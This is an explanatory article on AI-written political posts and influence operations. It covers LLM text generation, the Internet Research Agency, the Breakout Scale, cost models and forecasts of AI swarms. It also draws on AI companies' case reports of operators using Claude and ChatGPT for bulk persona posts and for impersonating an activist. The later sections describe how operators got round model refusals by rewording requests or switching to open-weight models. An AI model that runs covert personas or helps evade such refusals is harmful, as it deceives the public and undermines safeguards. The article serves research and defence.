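# AI-Written Political Posts on Social Media: Production, Influence Operations, Effects on Readers and Detection

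## What AI-written political posts are and how influence operations worked before them

AI-written political posts are social media posts and replies whose wording came wholly or mostly from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes by predicting the next piece of text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who gave Claude, the company's LLM chatbot, set talking points and hashtags and got back batches of exactly 50 tweets. The operator wanted the tweets to pass for the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans.

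The operator decided on the message before opening the chatbot, then used the chatbot to write posts in large numbers. Paid writers had done this writing for years before chatbots, and much of what investigators know about fake political opinion online comes from those older campaigns.

### How a language model writes a post

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer sequence until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole post is therefore a product of single steps, where the upright bar means "given":

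P(post | instruction) = P(w₁ | instruction) × P(w₂ | instruction, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | instruction, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model learns these probabilities in training. Developers first have it predict the next token across an enormous body of text, correcting it slightly after each error. They then train it on instructions paired with good answers, and on ratings of its own answers, so that it answers requests.

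After the text "The minister stopped the price", a model might give "hike" a probability of 50 percent, "increase" 30 percent and "rise" 15 percent (the numbers are invented). One draw might pick "hike" and another "rise", and each pick changes the probabilities of the words after it, so two runs of the same instruction soon produce different sentences. Both runs stay on the same point because the instruction remains in the sequence throughout. The variety is limited because the draws still favor probable wordings, and posts from one model tend to share habits of phrasing.

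Instructions control voice and language in the same way. If the instruction mentions a retired teacher, words that retired teachers use in the training text become more probable. Because that text covers many languages, the model can restate an English talking point in Swahili or Bengali without a translator, though usually less well in languages with little training text. Anthropic's cases include a French advertising agency's network that published in about 20 languages and rewrote the same news story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences. Another operation had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by one real activist to copy the activist's style.

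Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, but a request for a tweet praising a minister can look the same whether it comes from an admirer, a press officer or the owner of 200 fake accounts.

### Four uses that look alike on the page

A citizen may have a chatbot tidy a clumsy paragraph about a hospital closure, then post it under their own name. A campaign may have a chatbot draft posts for the candidate's official account, much as it would have used a speechwriter. A developer may build a bot that answers political questions and state in its profile that the replies are automated. An operator may run a hidden network of fake accounts, give each one a persona (an invented identity such as a mother, a veteran or a student), and fill them all with chatbot text.

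Only the hidden network is designed to deceive. Its readers think they are hearing from many people when they are hearing from one operator. The citizen's readers may overestimate how well the citizen writes, but that seems much less serious because the person and the opinion are both real. The other uses can become deceptive. A campaign deceives readers when it pays influencers to post its drafts as their own unprompted views. The developer of a labeled bot deceives them when the bot's profile discloses the software but omits the party that pays for it.

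Several overlapping terms cover the deceptive cases. An influence operation is an organized attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic defines it slightly more loosely, saying that operators "typically" conceal the origin, sponsorship or coordination. Astroturfing means making an organized campaign look like spontaneous public support. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines the political kind as centrally coordinated campaigns whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Coordinated inauthentic behavior, a term Facebook made standard, means accounts that work together while misrepresenting who runs them. Because the term concerns how accounts behave, a platform can remove a network on this ground without judging whether its posts are true.

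Whether a post hides its source, whether it is true and whether an AI wrote it are separate questions. Schoch and colleagues note that astroturfing accounts may or may not be automated and may or may not spread false claims, but they always misrepresent who is speaking and why. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, exposed a China-linked operation that drew on concerns many Americans sincerely hold about energy prices and the local impact of data centers, but whose operators hid who they were. A senator, by contrast, can write a falsehood without AI and post it from an official account. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* also separates these issues, judging an operation by the transparency of its origins, the quality of its content and its calls to action. Even a tool that correctly identified every AI-written post would not show whether the person behind the account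 was real or whether the claim was true.

### The Internet Research Agency

Before LLMs, anyone who wanted to post large numbers of made-up opinions had to pay people to write them. The best-known employer of these writers was the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that posted in support of the Russian government and, from 2014, also targeted American audiences.

The agency's employees wrote posts from briefs. Global Voices (2015) compared one brief with the resulting post, using documents that the St. Petersburg weekly Moi Region had obtained. On February 28, 2015, just after the killing of the Russian opposition leader Boris Nemtsov, the agency told its staff to suggest that Ukrainian officials might be involved and to present the murder as a provocation meant to stir up protests against the government. That same day, the employee behind "Natalya Drozdova", a persona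 with a blog and accounts on four social networks, published a post about the killing. "Natalya" wrote that she had been reading about the case since morning and was increasingly convinced that Nemtsov's own side had sacrificed him. She pointed out that his companion that night was a model from Kyiv, and called the murder a provocation. Most of the persona's other posts were about things like *Fifty Shades of Grey* parodies and a quarrel with a shopping mall janitor.

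The agency also set quotas. A post counted only if it had the assigned keywords in its headline and body, included a picture or video, and ran to at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 on the night shift. The agency's more than 400 employees did by hand what the Kenyan operator did with a chatbot, which was to make talking points look like somebody's own thoughts.

The US indictment of February 2018, reproduced in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*, gives the fullest description of the American side. Its contents are allegations, though they quote internal instructions and emails. According to prosecutors, by July 2016 more than 80 employees worked on the US project, in day and night shifts matched to American time zones and with lists of American holidays. Managers assigned a main account to publish material and auxiliary accounts to promote it with links and reposts. Reviewers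 checked whether posts seemed to come from Americans and sent back corrections. Some accounts drew large audiences, including one that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 100,000 followers.

Ferrara (2026), in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, counts 8.77 million tweets, in Cyrillic and Latin script, from 3,479 accounts in the agency's part of an archive that Twitter released. Of the hostile posts that Ferrara's method identified, 61 percent attacked people over religion, ethnicity or another group identity, and the rest attacked parties, politicians or foreign states.

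Hired writers also left traces, such as repeated wording, which Schoch and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of supervising them. Organizers want original and convincing posts, but writers want to get through the shift, and checking everyone's effort takes too much work, so writers copy. The researchers linked accounts that had posted or reposted the same message within one minute of each other. This method flagged more than 80 percent of the agency's accounts in its US campaign and about 1 percent of a comparison group of ordinary American users. Posting times also differed. Across the campaigns in the study, activity was concentrated in office hours and fell on days off, while regular users were busier in the evening.

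The operators also struggled with language. The Moscow Times reported that a former employee told the Russian channel Dozhd TV about posing as a "redneck from Kentucky", then as a struggling white worker from Minnesota, and 15 minutes later having to write in the slang of Black New Yorkers. Few people could do that well in a second language. *TexTrolls* (2019) looked for the agency's accounts partly by the function words, parts of speech and sentence structure that mark non-native English. Even in Russian, "a living human is hard to see" in posts written from talking points, the internet expert Anton Nossik said in the Moi Region story. An LLM can help with the language. OpenAI found that the operators of a later Russian campaign had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The website they were promoting still carried an unnatural phrase that looked like a literal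 translation, but its articles did not come from OpenAI's models.

Wages were another expense. Time reported that one former employee earned 45,000 rubles a month, then around $700. Another told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that writers produced up to 120 comments in an 11-hour shift, or one every five and a half minutes. If a writer on that wage kept up that pace for 22 days a month, each comment would have cost about 27 cents in pay alone, and a batch of 50 would have taken more than four and a half hours. The Russian newspaper RBC put spending on the US effort at about $2.3 million over the 2016 election cycle, including the salaries of 90 "US desk" employees, according to Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017). The indictment's much higher figure, over $1.25 million a month by September 2016, covers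 the agency's whole program, including its work aimed at Russians at home.

An LLM reduces all of these costs, so many researchers expected it to make propaganda cheaper. But it does not provide an audience, and an operator can fill a thousand accounts with fluent, varied posts that nobody outside the network sees.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation has spread. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and refined it in a chapter of Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). The rating depends on how many communities encounter the material and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include social networks,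 traditional media and statements by celebrities.

- Category One: one community on one platform. Twitter bots that only retweet each other belong here. So does a fiercely partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers, if its posts never leave that circle of believers. Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in this category.
- Category Two: several platforms without escaping the original community, or several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually got no response from real users. The Internet Research Agency reached several American communities in October 2019, but only on Instagram.
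- Category Three: several platforms, with several communities sharing the material on each. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, got this far in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts and videos.
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the material uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts in an article about a backlash against Starbucks. The report need not endorse the content, because bringing it to new readers is enough.
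- Category Five: a celebrity or politician amplifies it. Before the 2019 British election the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online, which took the operation straight from Two to Five.
- Category Six: the operation produces a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. The 2022 version also counts a credible risk of real-world effects, provided the operators show specific intent and apparent ability; generic threats do not qualify. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation known as Indian Chronicles.

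A long campaign can move up and down the scale. Spamouflage normally stayed in Category Two, but it briefly reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

The scale measures potential impact. Nimmo reasons that people cannot respond to material that never reaches them, so a low rating is good evidence that an operation failed, while a high rating shows that people were exposed to it but not whether anyone changed their mind. Ratings also depend on who assigns them. Anthropic gave a Category Three rating to a Bangladeshi operation whose videos appeared on several platforms, although the company found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels and profiles that carried them. The operation is arguably closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

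*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral, and works less well for those that build relationships or settle into a community. For example, the operation that copied an activist's writing style used a clone of the activist's Telegram account to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because the material it published stayed within its own outlets and amplifier accounts. That rating does not measure how persuasive the private conversations were.

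## Predictions of cheaper propaganda and coordinated AI accounts

Researchers began warning about AI-written propaganda several years before anyone exposed a large campaign that used it. The early warnings were mostly about cost, because more people could afford to run fake accounts if software could do the writing. More recent warnings are about LLMs that run the accounts themselves and work together. Skeptics reply that propagandists already had enough text.

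### The warnings around GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an LLM that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company could imagine several misuses, including automating the production of "abusive or faked content to post on social media". It spent the next nine months looking for signs of misuse before publishing the largest version.

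*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, apparently because of the press coverage. They showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could see much less of what governments and organized criminals were doing, so its search is weak evidence about the groups with the most money and motive. The researchers also found that GPT-2 needed a lot of human oversight to produce convincing messages consistently. They expected a substantial threat once somebody built an easy public tool for generating text in bulk, because unskilled people could then use it.

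GPT-3 followed in 2020. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got access before the public did and tested it on six propaganda tasks. According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), GPT-3 did best at writing varied short messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. The Internet Research Agency had paid its writers to do the same job. Messages aimed at particular groups took a person and the model working together. In one survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected.

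According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the CSET team did not expect GPT-3 to run a campaign alone and judged that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Russian agency. Because GPT-3's writing was so hard to tell from human writing, CSET advised defenders to target the fake accounts rather than try to work out who wrote the text.

### Actors, behavior and content

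In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts to predict specific ways language models could change influence operations. They grouped the changes by whether they affect the actors who run a campaign, their behavior or the content they post.

They expected lower costs to attract people who could not have afforded a campaign before. They also expected propaganda-for-hire firms to take on a larger role. A marketing firm has many legitimate reasons to use an LLM, so a developer that screens its customers will probably give it access. They cited a researcher who trained a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there as an early sign of what one person could do.

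AI would let operators run larger campaigns, test messages on more platforms and hold one-on-one conversations that would otherwise require too many paid staff. Their content would have fewer of the language errors and less of the copied text that exposed earlier networks.

Goldstein and colleagues also wrote that propagandists use long articles to make a case, but use floods of tweets or comments mainly to change readers' idea of what the public thinks. Those posts must appear to come from many people, and operators had struggled to write enough different material for all of them. The researchers called their assessment speculative and listed things they could not predict, including when the public would get an easy tool for writing tweets, although ChatGPT had come out about two months before they published.

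### What a post costs

Drafts from an LLM cost almost nothing, but somebody usually has to read them before they go out. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when the trade is worthwhile. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, then:

Human cost per post = w / L

With an LLM, the same worker reviews drafts. Let g be the cost of generating one draft, R the number of drafts the worker reviews in an hour, and p the share that are good enough to post. Each draft costs g + w/R, and the operator needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post:

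AI-assisted cost per post = (g + w / R) / p

If a worker earns $10 an hour and writes 5 posts an hour, each post costs $2. If the worker instead reviews 60 AI drafts an hour, and each draft costs $0.002 to generate, the total cost per draft is about $0.169. If 75 percent of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $0.169 / 0.75, or about $0.22. Nearly all of that is the reviewer's time, so making generation free would save less than a third of a cent per usable post. An operator who posted every draft without review would pay only $0.002 per post.

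Because g is so small, the LLM saves money roughly whenever R/L exceeds 1/p. The worker in the example reviews 12 times as fast as they write, so the LLM would about break even if one draft in 12 were usable. Musser more cautiously assumed that reviewing is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. The model used wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, based on a handful of reports about Russian operations.

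Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, an LLM broke even on average when 25 percent of its drafts were usable. At 75 percent, it saved about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million tweets, or roughly two-thirds of the writing cost. The 95 percent interval for the savings ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

AI saves less money per comment when wages are low. The previous section estimated that each comment by a Russian troll-factory employee cost about 27 cents in pay. At the same wage, with the review speed and usable share from the example, an AI-assisted comment would cost about 7 cents. Saving 20 cents a comment is unlikely to transform a government operation that already has hundreds of writers, but it could matter much more to a small group that could never have hired them.

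Musser also asked whether developers could make misuse too expensive by detecting propagandists and closing their accounts. If the only good LLM ran on a company's servers, hiring writers would become cheaper only if the company had roughly a 4 percent chance of catching the operator on each draft. But operators can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer being able to see or stop them. If that model produced usable drafts 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the company's, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets.

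### Accounts and readers become the scarce inputs

The calculation counts costs only until the post is ready to publish. Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing for them, and as writing gets cheaper, these other costs take up a larger share of the budget.

Opening an account is cheap. Most platforms check that a new user is real by texting a code to a phone number, and there is a market for these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok. At those prices, verifying a thousand X accounts would cost about $100. Prices are much higher in Japan and Australia, which the University of Cambridge attributes to photo ID rules and the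 cost of SIM cards.

Fake comments were also already cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, the price tracker behind the study, cites a 2022/2023 report by a NATO-accredited center in Riga that found €10 could buy 200 fake comments. That is 5 euro cents each, well below the 22 cents in the example.

An operator cannot buy a thousand accounts that real people follow for $100. A new account has no history or followers, and the platform may delete it before it gains any. An operator who wants influence therefore needs accounts that last and a way to reach readers.

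### AI swarms and false consensus

LLMs might help with the accounts too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, describe groups of AI agents, which are LLMs connected to software that lets them act, for example by reading a thread and posting a reply. They call such a group a malicious AI swarm if it:

- keeps persistent identities and a memory
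- works toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content
- adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses
- needs very little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Memory would let an account posing as a nurse complain about night shifts in March and still mention working them in June. Over months, the account could make friends in a local group and build the kind of history that new fake accounts lack. The agents would share a goal but write in different styles and post at different hours, so investigators would find fewer of the matching texts and posting times that exposed older networks. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and pass those that got the most likes and replies to its other accounts. Schroeder and colleagues think it could run millions of these tests.

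Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about false consensus. Suppose 20 people reply to a news post about higher bus fares, with 12 against the increase and 8 in favor. If an operator adds ten personas who support it, 18 of the 30 replies, or 60 percent, are in favor, and readers see a majority that does not exist. The ten replies don't need to contain good arguments or even false claims. The researchers argue that people update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so the apparent agreement can influence readers even if no single post would.

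They add that a large number of opinions is informative only if people formed them independently, because their different mistakes then partly cancel out. A reader may count the ten personas as ten separate opinions, although they all express one operator's view.

Most of this is a forecast. The paper describes the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. The events it documents are more limited. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that developers will collect them as training text for future LLMs. Neither example fits the definition of a swarm, because neither involves personas that remember, coordinate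 and respond to people.

*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an accompanying essay by three co-authors, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, goes further and says that swarms are "now emerging". It cites 968 X accounts in a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm that the US Justice Department said it disrupted in July 2024. The case is evidence that operators use AI to impersonate Americans in bulk, but the essay's figures do not show that the accounts adapted to their audience or ran with little supervision.

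In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which predated LLMs, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign of how slow and expensive human-run campaigns are, which AI could fix. But it may also be hard to reach people and change their minds, whoever does the writing.

### The case that demand and distribution are the limit

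Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of misinformation spreads further only if supply was short before, or if people wanted more than they could find. They see no evidence of either. False stories are plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, consumes most of them. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that people's circumstances matter more than supply. Attention is also limited, so additional posts compete for the same views.

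They doubt that better-written misinformation would change much, since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. LLMs can also help journalists. Because reliable content is far more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. An LLM can personalize a message but does not make the message cheaper to deliver, and targeted political advertising has had small effects at best.

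The 2024 elections fit this view fairly well. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that traditional sources of influence mattered more than generative AI that year. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the widespread catastrophe some had feared did not happen, but warn against mistaking this for stability.

Part of this objection does not apply to swarms. Simon, Altay and Mercier are mostly writing about false content that people seek out, whereas a persona that replies under a newspaper's post can reach readers the newspaper has already attracted. The reply may be a plain opinion, so figures on how little fake news people read are weak evidence of how often they see such replies. Coordinated likes may also push the reply higher in the feed. Some uses of swarms need almost no audience, such as harassing a journalist until they stop writing.

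In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier also mention chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". It is less speculative now that an operation has used a clone of an activist's Telegram account to talk with the activist's contacts. The three researchers also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies and that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

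Even so, a persona can still influence people only if they see its replies, the platform leaves the account up, and readers care what strangers think. The demand argument is a strong reason to doubt that ten times as much text means ten times as much influence, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few trusted personas could influence people in places where they already talk.

### What each side predicts

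Both sides accept that LLMs make text cheaper to produce, so finding AI-written posts in a campaign does not show which side is right. Their arguments imply different results on other questions.

| What to measure | If cheap text and coordination matter most | If demand and distribution are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New operators | Small groups run campaigns that once needed a large staff, and some find an audience | Small groups run more campaigns, but few find an audience |
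| Reach | Engagement from real people grows as operators add personas | Posts multiply while real engagement stays about the same, unless an influencer, news outlet or advertising budget carries them |
| Adaptation | Personas that respond to people build followings that scripted accounts do not | Responsive personas do little better than scripted ones |
| Perceived opinion | Readers who see many personas agree misjudge what the public thinks, and some change their own views | Readers mostly ignore the apparent majority, or notice it without changing their views |

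Researchers can test the predictions about operators and reach against records from exposed campaigns. Testing the last prediction requires an experiment with a control group, because a campaign's records do not show what its readers would have thought without it.

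## What AI companies' records show about how the posts are produced

Social media platforms usually notice an influence operation only after its posts are in circulation. The company whose chatbot the operators use may see it earlier, while they are still choosing targets and asking for drafts. OpenAI and Anthropic look for this kind of abuse, ban the accounts they find and publish some of the cases. Together, the published cases cover most of the process, from a client's order to a reply under someone's post, though no single case covers all of it.

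Much of the production process resembles that of the Internet Research Agency, which also had briefs, quotas and reviewers. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) compares more than 40 abusive networks, including scammers and hackers, that the company had reported since February 2024. Investigators repeatedly found people adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

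### From the client's order to the staff report

People, often paying clients, choose which side the posts take. Anthropic traced the network that published in about 20 languages to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network's sites supported different political camps, apparently depending on who was paying. They carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most favorable to its government, so Anthropic suspects a customer with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who the customer was.

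BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul, sold access to an election platform. The platform used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, and it controlled about a thousand fake X accounts. The firm presented the platform as a defense against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that the firm got one.

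Other sellers did this work alongside ordinary marketing. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connected "High Five", a covert campaign for Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., to Comm&Sense, a local marketing company. The same users had ChatGPT write commercial copy and sales pitches for the covert campaign. The Kenyan operator also used one template for both politics and retail brands. Buying influence as a service hides the client, who needs no staff or fake accounts. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that propaganda-for-hire firms would adopt LLMs, and these firms did, but a few selected cases cannot show whether the business is growing.

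Governments also order political posts, sometimes through contractors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign called "Data Center Bandwagon", which blamed AI data centers for rising electricity bills in the United States. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

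The operators then decide who will appear to be speaking. For the posts about electricity, they posed as Americans from various backgrounds. To reach Chinese people living abroad, they invented immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. These personas urged a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. The tactic, which OpenAI had not seen before, would have had a real person who already had an audience deliver the message.

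Operators usually draft posts in bulk. "High Five" had ChatGPT read posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then write large numbers of comments on each theme, typically of ten words or fewer. The operators of another Chinese campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for a set number of short, colloquial comments. The Bangladeshi operation used a program that prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time.

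Operators often have posts written and translated in a single request. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese used on the mainland and got back text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. The French agency also changed the tone of its articles for each region. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which helped Anthropic link the sites to one operator.

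When operators post the generated text, they often have their accounts reply to each other. In "Sneer Review", a likely Chinese operation in OpenAI's June 2025 report, a main account would post a comment and other accounts in the network would reply to it. The operators generated 220 comments about a video attacking a Pakistani activist. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so most of the apparent discussion was probably theirs. In another likely Chinese network, the same operator generated a post attacking Hong Kong democracy activists for one account and a post defending them for another.

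Some operators also approach real users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the promotion of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts about the institute's articles and to write replies to Substack writers, usually asking them to follow the institute. AI played only a supporting part. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name.

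The staff who run these operations also have to account for their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that defended a Russian man whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Its instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. The people behind "Sneer Review", another operation, had ChatGPT draft what looked like an internal performance review, and its timelines and account maintenance tasks closely matched the activity OpenAI saw online.

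A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to manage the writers at a radio station. Claude drew up scoring rules and a three-strike dismissal process, then recommended which employees to keep. Schoch and colleagues had attributed much of the copying in older campaigns to the difficulty of checking how hard writers worked. An LLM can make that checking easier even when people still do the writing.

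### How far the posts traveled

The companies rate most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six.

| Operation | Who ran it | Output | Reach the company found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | One operator, plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition | Batches of 50 tweets | No real audience beyond its own network | One |
| French agency network (Anthropic) | LKM Company | About 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts, at least 8,913 articles | Little observable engagement | Two |
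| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic) | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers | No evidence that it reached real communities | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist (Anthropic) | People with ties to an exiled opposition group | Private conversations, Instagram networks and AI-generated spokespeople | Mostly the group's own outlets; real engagement unknown | Two |
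| "Fish Food" (OpenAI) | Users with ties to Rybar, a Russian media network | Posts and comments for Rybar and for accounts with no declared connection to it | Wide spread on X and Telegram, but no mainstream coverage | Top of Three |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (OpenAI) | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Short comments and images | No meaningful spread | No separate rating |
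| "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI) | Users whose requests suggested ties to China's public security system | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Operators in Russia | Promotional posts and replies | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers | Low end of Three |

"Fish Food" offers the most direct evidence about why some posts get more views than others. One of its users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The tweet with the most views (over 150,000) came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest (57) came from an account with 827.

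OpenAI infers that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI wrote the text. The figures partly support this. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so something else probably widened the gap, such as the wording, the time of posting or a repost by another popular account. Six tweets are too few to separate these causes. Because AI wrote all six, they also cannot show whether a human writer would have done better on the same accounts.

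Other cases also suggest that distribution matters more than drafting. The operation about the alleged cult leader ran Facebook pages whose posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, yet OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because Argentine news sites had published some of its articles. A Russian campaign aimed at Africa got the same rating for the same reason, and its articles carried the name of a scholar who does not appear to exist. In Anthropic's cases, state media had the largest real audiences. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic also reached Category Four because its operator had a radio station that broadcast the material every day.

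Mass posting drew little engagement. A ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. The unit reported these figures itself, but its staff had little reason to understate their results.

This is roughly what we would expect from Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about demand and distribution. It does not rule out the danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe, because most of these accounts made little effort to build relationships with readers.

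### From single prompts to persistent agents

In most of these cases, someone asked a model for text and then posted it by other means. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an exception, an operator who ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Besides writing the personas' comments, Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, depending on the client's political aims.

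The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator wanted steady, long-term engagement and had the personas express fairly moderate views. OpenAI later linked the operator to an actor whose accounts it had banned from ChatGPT in 2024.

By 2026 some operators kept lists of approved sources, banned words and political doctrine in files that Claude reused, instead of explaining the job again in each session. Anthropic linked one such operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In hundreds of sessions, a file gave the operation's "Deadshot" persona the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operation also had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and Anthropic rated it Category Three.

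People connected to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, shared a Claude-based agent called "Viktor" but worked in separate workspaces, each with its own long-term memory. One person loaded the group's founding doctrine for others to reuse. Viktor could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

This agent posed as a real activist on Telegram. The operation analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, job, politics and arrest history. A leak of those files could be more dangerous to the people profiled than any propaganda they received.

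Viktor had several features of the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, including memory, a shared objective and activity on several platforms. It also responded to people in live conversations. But it needed a lot of supervision, because a committee approved content and human correctors reviewed it. The Bangladeshi program needed much less, since one person could leave it to generate stories and queue videos well in advance. However, it produced the same kind of batch each time, regardless of how viewers reacted. Anthropic does not describe any operation in which a large group of agents learned from readers' reactions and ran a campaign with little human help.

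### What the models refused

Claude and ChatGPT refused some requests, usually the most openly abusive ones. One operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them, and Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote comments for "Data Center Bandwagon" but refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

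Refusals seldom ended an operation. The operator in the Central African Republic switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's dossiers as political defamation, the operators proposed milder wording and kept working toward the same result. An editor working with Russian state media told Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified.

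Other operators carried on without a model that had refused to help. In October 2025 the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm those experiments, but it found one of the campaign's hashtags on posts that hardly anyone had seen.

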